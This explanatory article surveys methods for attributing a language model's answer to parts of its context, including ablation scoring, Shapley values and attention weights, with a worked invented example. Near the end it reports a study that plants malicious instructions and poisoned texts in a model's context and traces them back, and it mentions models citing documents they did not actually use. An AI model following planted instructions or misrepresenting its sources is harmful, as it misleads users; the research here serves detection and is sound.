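# Testing whether the top-ranked parts of a language model's context are enough to produce its answer

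## What does it mean for an answer to come from part of the context?

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it. In many applications the prompt contains more than the user's question. A search component may find documents that look relevant and put them before the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, and an assistant may add stored notes or earlier turns of the conversation. This added material is the context. It lets the model answer from private or recent information that its training data lacked. But the answer doesn't reliably show where it came from, and the prompt may contain dozens of passages, most of them irrelevant to the question.

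*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for the problem of finding the parts of the context that led a model to a particular statement. Researchers first divide the context into pieces, which many papers call "sources". A piece is any unit they can delete or keep, such as a fact, a sentence, a passage or a whole document. An attribution method gives each piece an attribution score, a number for how much the piece contributed to the answer. These scores rank the pieces, and the k highest form the top-k set. The natural way to check the ranking is to run the model again with only the top-k set in the prompt, or with everything except the top-k set, and see whether it still gives the same answer. This requires a way to measure how likely the model is to give a particular answer.

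### Scoring the same answer under a changed context

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step probabilities. For a context C, a query Q and an answer R made of the tokens r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on:

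p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

If the answer is "born in Oslo" and its three tokens have probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Fixed-response scoring uses this quantity to compare two contexts. The experimenter first runs the model on the full context and stores its answer. Next comes an ablation, which means running the model again with some pieces of the context deleted or replaced by a placeholder. In this second run the model writes nothing new. It receives the altered context, the query and the stored answer, and the experimenter reads off the probability that it assigns to each token of that answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the effect of deleting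 one piece s as

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s).

A large positive number means that the answer became much less likely once s was removed. For instance, if the probability falls ninefold, from 0.9 to 0.1, the difference in natural logarithms is about 2.2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a much lower threshold, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of two or more.

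*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) explains why the answer is held fixed instead of generated again after the deletion. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so if the model opened its second answer with a different word, later words would change for that reason alone. The comparison would then mix the effect of the deleted piece with the effect of the new opening. With the answer held fixed, the total shift is exactly the sum of the shifts at each token, so one can see where the deletion mattered. If the probabilities of the words in "born in Oslo" change from 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05, the whole tenfold fall comes from "Oslo".

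The drawback of using likelihood is that it scores only one exact wording. An ablation may make "born in Oslo" less likely and "a native of Oslo" more likely, though both give the user the same answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore have the model generate a new answer and check whether it is correct, arguing that likelihood only measures confidence in particular tokens. Generating a new answer also works for commercial models that return text without probabilities. But it is less sensitive, since removing a piece of the context can change the probabilities considerably without changing the final answer. For a one-word answer, such as the name of a month, the two methods give similar results. Most of the difficulties below arise with either method.

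### What caused the answer and what supports it

"The answer came from this passage" can mean that the passage supports the answer or that it caused the model to write it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. A source corroborates a statement if it contains the same words or a paraphrase of them, or if the statement follows logically from it. This doesn't depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the sentence if a different model had written it. Contributive attribution is counterfactual, because it depends on what the model would have done without the source. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind, where the counterfactual is a second model trained without the document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied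 the idea to the context, where testing the counterfactual only requires deleting the source and running the model again.

Each kind of attribution can find a source that the other misses. Suppose a model misreads a sentence in the context and states something false. A corroborative method finds no source, because nothing in the context supports the statement, but a contributive method finds the misread sentence, which someone trying to correct the error needs.

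The opposite case, in which a document supports the answer but didn't contribute to it, is harder to notice. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that has to name the capital of Germany, with a document in its context that gives the capital as Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced the answer from what it learned in training and then attached a document that agreed. They call this post-rationalization, and in their experiments it affected up to 57% of citations. The output is the same whether or not the model used the document, so checking the citation against the document can't show which happened. They therefore define a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it.

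Keeping and removing pieces of the context are both tests of the contributive kind, since they involve changing the input and observing the output. What they can establish about causes depends on which of two meanings of "cause" one uses.

### Necessary, sufficient and redundant

A set of pieces is necessary for an answer if the answer disappears when the set is deleted and everything else stays. It is sufficient if the answer comes back when the set is all that the model receives. The removal test checks necessity and the keep test checks sufficiency. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, computed both by fixed-response scoring, for sentences E that a model had cited:

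- Probability drop (necessity): log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without E)
- Probability hold (sufficiency): log p(R | E) − log p(R | C)

A large drop indicates that the cited sentences were necessary. If the hold is near zero or above, the answer is at least about as likely with those sentences alone as with the whole context, which indicates that they were sufficient.

Necessity and sufficiency are related, but too loosely for a measurement of one to stand in for the other. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured both for eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, a model had to match a client with a financial advisor, using 18 facts about the client, and name the three facts that influenced it most. To measure necessity, they changed a single fact to the most different valid value and counted how often the recommendation changed.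 To measure sufficiency, they kept that fact, masked the other 17, and counted how often the original recommendation came back. Across models, the correlation between the named facts' rankings by necessity and by sufficiency ranged from 0.18 to 0.35. In a second task, rating prompts for risk, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.87.

In the same experiment, the list of 13 advisors stayed in the prompt throughout, because without it there would have been nothing to recommend. In every keep test, "sufficient" means enough when combined with whatever else the experimenter leaves in place, which includes at least the question.

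Necessity and sufficiency differ in ordinary documents mainly because of redundancy, meaning that the information in one piece is also available elsewhere. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking the way to a café. One person says to go straight and turn left, another repeats the advice, a third says to take the second right, and the walker turns left. Sengupta and colleagues would credit mainly the first speaker, because the second added nothing new. But the first speaker's advice adds nothing to the second's either, and their proposed measure, the information a piece provides beyond all the others, gives exact duplicates a score of zero each. Either piece of advice would have been sufficient without the other, so neither was necessary on its own.

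Here, a copy is another piece that states the same fact by itself. Copies are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined benchmark questions about long reports, papers and slide decks. Annotators had marked where the evidence for each question was. In 19.5% of the 154 applicable test questions, a required fact also appeared outside the marked place, often in a sentence repeating a value from a chart. Human reviewers who rechecked a sample found copies the first count missed, so the true share is probably higher.

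A model may also have learned the same information in training. It can use this in-weights knowledge without the context, so deleting a passage does not remove it. Trinh and colleagues point out that this makes a low attribution score ambiguous, because the passage may be irrelevant or may repeat what the model already learned.

### Enough for the model and enough for a reader

A set of pieces passes the keep test if the model repeats its answer when given only those pieces. This is behavioural sufficiency, which describes what a particular model does. Informational sufficiency holds if a careful reader could derive the answer from the text.

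*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the informational kind, in which a context is sufficient for a question if there is a plausible answer given the information in the context. The answer need not be true, since a document with a wrong date still contains enough information to extract a date. The reader may combine facts but may not invent the links between them. For example, a context stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born, unless it also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) makes the underlying point that whether passages answer a question depends on the question and the passages, not on the model that reads them.

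Models often answer even when the context doesn't contain enough information. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of questions whose context was insufficient. They attribute most of this to knowledge stored in the models' weights, and some of it to lucky guesses on yes/no questions and to contexts that supplied one missing link. Chen and colleagues told 12 smaller open models to reply "unanswerable" whenever the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 insufficient cases. The same models also refused to answer up to 29.7% of the cases with sufficient evidence.

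A keep test can therefore mislead in two ways. The model may repeat its answer from pieces that do not contain it, partly through prior knowledge or luck, or it may fail to repeat an answer that the pieces plainly imply. The risk from prior knowledge is large on popular test sets. HotpotQA, for example, is a widely used set of 7,405 questions that each require two facts. When *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) discarded the questions that GPT-4o could answer without any context, 2,291 remained. An example with invented names avoids the problem of prior knowledge.

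### Five pieces and four runs

Orlo, Venn and Halden are made-up companies. Suppose we ask a language model in which month Orlo's owner opened its Lisbon office. The context has five pieces.

| Piece | What it states |
|---|---|
| A1 | Venn owns Orlo |
| A2 | Venn owns Orlo (in other words) |
| C1 | Venn's Lisbon office opened in March |
| C2 | Venn's Lisbon office opened in March (in other words) |
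| E | Halden's Lisbon office opened in June |

The answer is "March", which follows from who owns Orlo and when that owner opened the office. A1 and A2 are copies of each other, and so are C1 and C2. A1 and C1 are not copies, because they support the answer only together. E is a distractor that is on topic but doesn't help answer the question.

Suppose the probability of "March" is 0.9 whenever the prompt contains at least one A and at least one C, and 0.1 otherwise. The lower number is close to the chance of a blind guess among twelve months. It is a simplification, because a real model that saw C1 and E without knowing the owner might well divide its probability between March and June. The simplification doesn't change the logic, and it makes every result easy to check.

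Suppose a ranking method ranks A1 and C1 highest, so the top-2 set is {A1, C1}. Trinh and colleagues evaluate such a set with four runs that differ only in the context. In this example, the results are as follows.

| Run | Pieces in the prompt | Probability of "March" |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | A1, A2, C1, C2, E | 0.9 |
| No context | none | 0.1 |
| Keep only {A1, C1} | A1, C1 | 0.9 |
| Remove {A1, C1} | A2, C2, E | 0.9 |

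The full context raises the probability of the answer by 0.8 compared with no context. The recovery ratio and the removal loss express the results of the keep and removal tests as shares of that gain. Keeping only A1 and C1 restores all of the gain, so {A1, C1} is sufficient. It is also sufficient in the informational sense, since a reader could derive "March" from those two sentences. Removing them takes away none of the gain, so {A1, C1} is not necessary. Both measurements are accurate, but someone who ran only the keep test would report that the answer came from A1 and C1, while someone who ran only the removal test would report that they made no difference.

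The two tests disagree because they give the model different parts of the context. The keep run includes only A1 and C1, so its result doesn't depend on what else the original context contained. The removal run's result depends entirely on what remains after A1 and C1 are deleted. If the context had never included A2 and C2, that deletion would have left only E, the probability would have fallen to 0.1, and the pair would have counted as both sufficient and necessary.

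Combining the two tests into one score can hide which test a set passes. Chuang and colleagues add their drop and hold together, which gives log p(R | E) − log p(R | C without E), where E is the cited sentences. The set {A1, C1} is sufficient but not necessary, and it scores log 0.9 − log 0.9, or zero. The set {A1, A2} is necessary but not sufficient, and it also scores zero. Keeping only that set gives a probability of 0.1 because the month is missing, and removing it gives 0.1 because the owner's name is missing.

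Any A together with any C would have produced the same four numbers, so the pair the ranking chose is only one of four equally good pairs. It is still unknown whether the model used A1 or A2 in the original run, and further deletions cannot show which. As Yuan and colleagues note, when two places state the same fact, masking one, the other or both cannot reveal which of them the model read.

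## How are pieces of context ranked by removing them?

The Orlo example started with A1 and C1 already ranked highest. Many ranking methods use the same operation as the removal test, ablation with fixed-response scoring. Let v(S) be the probability of the stored answer when the context contains only the pieces in the set S. A context of n pieces has 2ⁿ such sets, which is 32 for the Orlo example and more than a million for twenty pieces, so an experimenter can run only a small fraction of them on a long document. The methods differ in which sets they run and how they turn the results into one score per piece. Even in a context of five sentences, three of the methods each give different scores.

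### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out applies the earlier deletion formula to each piece in turn, so a piece's score is the drop in the answer's log-probability when only that piece is missing. This takes n + 1 runs, one on the full context and one for each deletion. In the Orlo example, all six runs give "March" a probability of 0.9, because every deletion leaves at least one A and one C in place. Every piece therefore scores 0, so the scores don't distinguish the four pieces that state the needed facts from the distractor E.

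Leave-one-out takes a lot of computation. A Wikipedia article in TyDi QA, a common question-answering test set, has 166 sentences on average, so the method needs about 167 runs per article, each over all or nearly all of the text. Liu and colleagues' system, AttriBoT, combines several ways to reduce this computation.

The simplest way to reduce the computation is caching. What a language model computes for a token doesn't depend on later tokens, so if the experimenter deletes the fortieth sentence, the model can reuse what it computed for the first thirty-nine. Averaged over all sentences, this saves about half the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, with scores that matched the originals apart from rounding error.

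Scoring groups of pieces before individual ones also reduces computation. For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, ordinary leave-one-out deletes each of the 100 sentences in turn. The hierarchical version first deletes each of the ten paragraphs in turn, keeps the two whose deletion hurts the answer most, joins them into a short context, and runs leave-one-out on their 20 sentences. Ordinary leave-one-out requires about 7.7 times as much arithmetic as the hierarchical version, according to Liu and colleagues' formula.

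The shortcut assumes that the effect of deleting a paragraph roughly equals the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the Orlo example, the assumption fails if A1 and A2 make up one paragraph, because their separate scores add up to 0 but deleting the paragraph lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The paragraph stage would give this paragraph a high score, but the sentence stage would still score A1 and A2 at 0 if both were kept along with at least one C.

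Using a smaller model to score the deletions saves the most computation. The large model writes the answer, and a small model from the same family computes the probability of that answer after each deletion. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. A more careful variant uses the small model only to discard low-scoring sentences, then rescores the rest with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores under the large model.

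Combining these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in some settings, so that attributing an answer took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. Liu and colleagues judged the approximations mainly by how well they recovered the sentences that exact leave-one-out scored highest. An accurate approximation is therefore faster, but it still gives A1 and C1 scores of zero, as exact leave-one-out does.

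Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, studied the minimum number of evaluations leave-one-out needs. Their algorithm estimates all n scores to within an error proportional to ε, using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε evaluations, regardless of the length of the context. They proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

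The algorithm can suppress a token partly, on a continuous scale that ends in deletion. It measures how the answer's probability responds when random combinations of tokens are slightly suppressed, then extrapolates to complete deletion. The extrapolation works only if its higher-order terms shrink quickly, a condition called stability. Each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run because it computes derivatives inside the model, so the method can't be used on commercial models that return only text. Liaw and colleagues tested it on a small retrieval task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the measurements were consistent with stability.

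### Random ablations and a linear surrogate

Leave-one-out removes only one piece of context at a time. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) instead removes many pieces at once, then works out which of them mattered. It has four steps.

1. Draw a random subset of the pieces, keeping each one with probability one half, and delete the rest.
2. Run the model on this subset and record the probability p of the stored answer. Convert it to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
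3. Repeat, usually between 32 and 256 times.
4. Fit a surrogate model that predicts the logit as a constant plus one weight for every piece present. The weights are the attribution scores.

Step 2 converts probabilities to logits because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a logit, like a weighted sum, can take any value. A probability of 0.9 becomes a logit of about 2.2, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.1 becomes about −2.2.

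The number of runs no longer depends directly on the number of pieces. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the 98 sentences of a text about Antarctica with 32 ablations. Thirty-two measurements can't determine 98 unknown weights by themselves, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit them perfectly. ContextCite therefore fits the surrogate with LASSO, a regression that minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. Doing so is reasonable if few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually the case for individual statements in summaries and answers. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, and deleting both changed the logit by about the sum of their separate effects.

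Suppose an experimenter runs all 32 subsets in the Orlo example and fits the surrogate directly to the probabilities by ordinary least squares, with no penalty. Each piece's weight is then the average probability with the piece present minus the average with it absent. When A1 is present, the model also needs at least one C. Three quarters of these subsets contain one, so the average is 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.7. When A1 is absent, the model needs A2 and at least one C. Three eighths of these subsets contain both, so the average is 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/8 = 0.4. A1 therefore scores 0.3, as do A2, C1 and C2 by symmetry, and E scores 0.

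This is an improvement on leave-one-out, since the relevant pieces now stand apart from the distractor. But a top-2 set still has to come from a four-way tie. Four of the six possible pairs combine an A with a C and are sufficient. The other two, {A1, A2} and {C1, C2}, leave the probability at 0.1, so breaking the tie at random gives an insufficient pair one time in three. With only a few random ablations, sampling noise would break the tie, and the result would look like a real ranking.

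The surrogate can't separate the good pairs from the bad ones because it only adds up weights. It predicts a probability of 0.55 both after deleting {A1, C1} and after deleting {A1, A2}, but the true values are 0.9 and 0.1. Using logits changes the size of each weight to about 1.65, but the two predictions are still equal.

#### ContextCite's two measures

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated attribution scores with two measures. With N for the full set of pieces, the top-k log-probability drop is

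log v(N) − log v(N without the top-k set).

A larger drop counts as a better ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023 to trace a model's predictions to its training data, instead uses a fresh batch of random ablations. For each ablation, the evaluator uses the sum of the remaining pieces' scores as a prediction. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, which compares their rank orders. A value of 1 means the predictions put all the ablations in the right order.

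Both measures test the effect of removing pieces of context, but neither tests whether the top-ranked pieces are enough on their own. The top-k drop is measured with everything except the top-k pieces still in the prompt. The linear datamodeling score uses contexts with about half of the pieces removed at random, so unless the document is very short, it almost never tests the top few pieces alone.

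In the Orlo example, the insufficient pair {A1, A2} has a top-2 drop of log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2, the largest possible, while the sufficient pair {A1, C1} has a drop of 0. An evaluator comparing two rankings by this measure would prefer the one whose top-2 set can't produce the answer. The four tied weights have a linear datamodeling score of about 0.78 over all 32 subsets, which is fairly high for weights that can't be used to find a sufficient pair.

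ContextCite performed well on both measures when it appeared in 2024. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, using models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and ran a smaller check on a model with 70 billion. With 32 ablations, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and more ablations improved it further. It worked less well when the pieces were single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried shortening the context to the top-ranked pieces, which is closer to a keep test. These results come from the small open models of that year, and ContextCite now serves mostly as a baseline. For example, Liu and colleagues reported that AttriBoT approximated leave-one-out as well as ContextCite did, with orders of magnitude less compute.

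### Shapley values

Whether A1 helps depends on what else is in the context. It adds nothing when A2 is already there, and nothing when both Cs are missing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members, averages over these situations. Start with an empty context, add the pieces one at a time in a random order, and note how much the probability changes when piece i enters. The average change over all possible orders is the Shapley value of i:

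φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

In the Orlo example, A1 raises the probability by 0.8 if it enters after at least one C and before A2. A1 comes before A2 in 12 of the 24 possible orders of A1, A2, C1 and C2, but in 6 of those it comes first, before any C. That leaves 6 orders, so the Shapley value of A1 is 0.8 × 6/24 = 0.2. The other three relevant pieces also get 0.2, and E gets 0.

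Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, list four properties that make the Shapley value attractive for dividing credit. The scores add up to the total gain, here 0.8. Pieces that play the same role get the same score, and a piece that never changes anything gets zero. If v is the sum of two other functions, each piece's score is the sum of its scores under those two functions. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Leave-one-out lacks the first, since its scores in the Orlo example add up to 0. But because the Shapley value gives interchangeable pieces the same score, A1 and A2 tie, and their scores can't be used to choose which one to keep.

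Calculating Shapley values exactly requires all 2ⁿ sets. One common approximation averages over e randomly sampled orders, which takes about e × n runs. Another, KernelSHAP, fits a linear surrogate much as ContextCite does, but weights the sampled sets so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, used KernelSHAP to score retrieved documents and allowed ten runs per document, or all 2ⁿ if that was fewer. Five documents get the full 32 runs, while ten documents get 100 of the 1,024. They made the estimates more accurate without more model runs by repeating the regression on different samples of the same runs and averaging the results.

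*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared leave-one-out with Shapley values for deciding which passages to drop. It found leave-one-out less accurate and less robust, but reasonable when computation is limited.

#### Exact values for a different question

Two methods avoid the exponential cost by replacing v with a function that is easier to compute. They compute exact Shapley values for that function, but these values do not describe how the model's answer responds to deletions.

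MaxShapley uses a language model to split the finished answer into key points and score how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the highest score any member has for each point, averaged over the points. The Shapley values for a single point follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose three sources support a point with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The first two share the part up to 0.6 equally and get 0.3 each. The first source alone covers the remaining 0.3, so the final values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

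Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on questions with six candidate sources each. On the MuSiQue data set, the top-ranked sources agreed closely with human relevance labels (a Jaccard index of 0.88, where 1 is perfect overlap), and MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that the exhaustive calculation needed. KernelSHAP needed about fifteen times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. Patel and colleagues wanted to pay publishers fairly for what they contribute to search answers, and how well a source supports the answer may well be the right basis for that. But this is corroborative attribution, as defined in the previous section, because the scores would be the same if the model had written the same answer from memory.

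The exhaustive calculation generated a new answer for every subset and had the judge grade it, but their comparison showed that these grades could be inconsistent. Two answers with the same meaning received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. Noise that large can hide the contribution of a single source. Fixed-response scoring avoids this problem because it doesn't involve grading answers.

In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with a simple lookup procedure. For every token in the context, it stores a numerical representation of the text just before that token. To attribute the word "March" in an answer, it finds the stored passages most similar to the text leading up to "March" and predicts the next word by a vote among the tokens that followed those passages. A set of context tokens has value 1 if the vote produces "March" and 0 otherwise. Computing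 exact Shapley values for this procedure takes a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of tokens. Xiao and colleagues reported accuracy 11–23% higher than earlier methods at locating the evidence for particular words, such as names and years.

This works well for finding where a word came from, but not for finding everything an answer depends on. In the voting procedure, a context token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token. C1 and C2 can get positive credit because they contain "March", but A1 and A2 can't, even though the question is unanswerable without one of them.

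### Searching over groups of pieces

Estimating Shapley values for 200 passages with ten sampled orders takes about 2,000 runs. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou et al., 2025) reduces this number by searching for the top K pieces without scoring all the others individually. The method repeatedly splits the context in half until it has more than K groups. It then scores the groups, keeps the K best, splits each of them in half, and repeats until every remaining group is a single piece.

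For 200 passages and K = 5, the search starts with 8 groups of 25 and never scores more than 10 groups at once. It finishes after six rounds, which take fewer than 600 runs in total with ten sampled orders per round. In general, the number of runs grows with e × K × log n instead of e × n.

In the Orlo example, whether the search finds a sufficient pair can depend on the grouping. Suppose that K = 2 and the first splits produce the groups {A1, A2}, {C1}, {C2} and {E}. The group of As is now indispensable, so its Shapley value is 0.53, while C1 and C2 get 0.13 each. The search keeps the As and one of the Cs, say C1. Pruning C2 makes C1 indispensable, so in the next round C1 scores 0.53, against 0.13 for each A. The search ends with C1 and one of the As, which are sufficient together. But if the first splits had produced {A1}, {A2}, {C1} and {C2, E}, all four groups would have tied at 0.2,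 and the search could have kept both As and discarded both Cs.

Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds the responsible pieces when the model gives the answer only if all of them are present, or when any one of them is enough. The proof assumes that K is large enough and the Shapley values are exact. It doesn't cover the Orlo example, where the answer requires one piece from each of two groups.

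They add two refinements. The first averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions across the sampled orders, because most orders give little information about a piece that works only in combination with others. In the Orlo example, applying this to single pieces and including all orders would raise the scores of the four relevant pieces from 0.2 to 0.8. These pieces would stand out more clearly from the distractor but would still be tied. The second refinement runs the search with several scoring methods and gives each piece its highest score.

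One of those scoring methods is the reverse of leave-one-out. It gives the model each piece alone and records the probability of the answer, so it runs a separate keep test on every piece. In the Orlo example, all five pieces score 0.1 because no single sentence is enough to produce the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the search by planting a malicious instruction five times at random places in long documents. They then split the documents into 100-word passages and tried to recover the ones that caused the model's wrong answer. The table gives each method's precision, which is the share of the passages it returned that contained the instruction. The ranges cover three data sets, and the model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

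| Method | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 |
| Shapley values, 5 sampled orders | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 |

Leave-one-out fails here for the same reason as in the Orlo example. Deleting any one copy of the instruction leaves four others. TracLLM does very well, but so does testing each passage alone, which takes about a hundredth of the computation. This is the easiest case for a one-passage test, because each copy of the instruction works without the others. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues added five false texts, most of which could mislead the model on their own, to a search database. TracLLM reached a precision of 0.78–0.89, against 0.75–0.87 for testing single passages. The group search should help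 most when an answer depends on several pieces together, which these two experiments hardly test.

### Which ablations determine the scores

The three sets of scores for the Orlo example differ because the methods apply the same function v to contexts of different sizes.

| Method | Runs for n pieces | Sizes of context it uses | Score of A1, A2, C1, C2 | Score of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | n and n − 1 | 0 each | 0 |
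| Linear surrogate, random ablations | chosen by the experimenter | mostly near n/2 | 0.3 each | 0 |
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ, or about e × n with sampling | all sizes, weighted equally | 0.2 each | 0 |

The three rows disagree because the pieces interact. If their effects added up, the rows would agree whatever the size of the context. The middle row also shows a limitation of ContextCite for keep tests. With 98 sentences, its random ablations usually keep between 39 and 59, so using its weights to predict what three sentences would do alone means extrapolating far outside the data.

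Using contexts of only one size is worse still, because the scores may stay undetermined however many runs one collects. Behnam (2026) proved this in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* for AI agents that store memories and retrieve some of them for each task. The agent's log records which memories it retrieved and whether it succeeded. A developer would like to learn each memory's value from the log, and Behnam defines this as the memory's Shapley value averaged over the tasks. If the agent always retrieves exactly k memories, the log doesn't determine the value of any memory, no matter how long it grows.

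Behnam illustrates the point with four memories and k = 2. The agent retrieves each of the six possible pairs once, so the log has six runs for four unknown values. Suppose the expected success rate is the baseline rate for a run with no memories plus the values of the two memories retrieved. Here are two sets of numbers that fit such a log.

| | Baseline | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Memory 3 | Memory 4 |
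|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Version Y | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Versions X and Y give the same result for all six pairs of memories. For example, memories 1 and 2 together give 0.8 in both versions, and memories 3 and 4 give 0.4. Version Y adds 0.1 to every memory and subtracts 0.2 from the baseline, and these changes cancel because every run includes exactly two memories. But memory 4 contributes nothing in version X and 0.1 in version Y. More runs with two memories can't show which version is right. Adding one run with a single memory and one with three can, because the changes no longer cancel in those runs.

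In this additive case, the pairs determine the differences between the values, so the pieces can be ranked even though the values are unknown. If pieces interact, even ranking them may be impossible. In the Orlo example, every single-piece context gives 0.1 and every four-piece context gives 0.9, so an experimenter who tried only one of these sizes could not tell the distractor from the other pieces.

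Varying the size solves this problem, but more sizes are needed when pieces interact. Behnam shows that if up to d pieces can have a joint effect, determining all the effects requires at least d + 1 different sizes. In the Orlo example, all four relevant pieces have a joint effect, so at least five sizes are needed.

Varying the size isn't always enough. Behnam pooled the paragraphs of 300 HotpotQA questions into one store of 2,971 memories and varied the number retrieved between three, five and eight. As long as each retrieval took the top of one fixed ranking, the log determined the values of only 0.1% of the memories. The larger sets always contained the smaller ones, so the sets never separated the highest-ranked memories from one another. Behnam's method, LEDGER, also fills about two fifths of each retrieval with relevant memories that the agent has rarely used. This raised that share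 to 79.7% but lowered answer accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, the same rule improved accuracy by 2.7 points.

Behnam checked logs from fourteen memory benchmarks in 55 configurations and found none that determined the value of even one memory. Standard regression software returns a number for every memory, even when the data don't support one, and gives no warning. LEDGER first checks which values the log determines, estimates those, and reports the others as undetermined.

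The theorem is about logs, and a researcher who can rerun the model on any subset can choose a better set of ablations. ContextCite's random subsets vary in size automatically, and the sampled orders used for Shapley estimates include every size from zero to n. The problem returns when the runs all keep the same number of pieces, or when they use a series of top-1, top-2 and top-3 sets in which each contains the one before. It also returns when two pieces always appear or disappear together. In the additive case, the runs can then determine at most the sum of the two pieces' values, and LEDGER merges such a pair into one memory. Similarly, an experimenter who deletes only whole paragraphs can learn the value of each paragraph, but not how that value divides among its sentences.

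## Can attention, text similarity or the model's own account rank the pieces as well?

Most of the methods in the previous section need many extra runs of the model for every answer they explain. Rankings that take less compute use attention weights, other signals from inside the model, text similarity, or the model's own statement of what mattered. Attention weights can rank the pieces almost as well as the ablation methods, but only after ablations have identified which weights are reliable. For the other internal signals, most of the evidence comes from human labels instead of ablations. Text similarity fails when the irrelevant passages are on the same topic as the relevant ones, and the model's own account only partly matches ablation results.

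### Attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To produce a token, a transformer mixes in information from earlier tokens in proportions set by attention weights. A model has dozens of layers, each with multiple attention heads, and every head has its own weights, which add up to 1 over the available tokens. The model computes these weights while writing the answer, so a ranking based on them needs no further runs.

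The simplest such ranking averages the attention weights over all heads. In the ContextCite experiments of 2024, this worked nearly as well as the surrogate for some models and badly for others. One likely reason is that averaging counts every head equally, although heads have different functions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a question about kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal in a football report. While the model wrote its answer, one head had high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the lengths in yards of his three field goals. Two other heads had high weights on apparently unrelated words.

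Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient θ(h) instead:

score(s) = Σ θ(h) × a(h, s),

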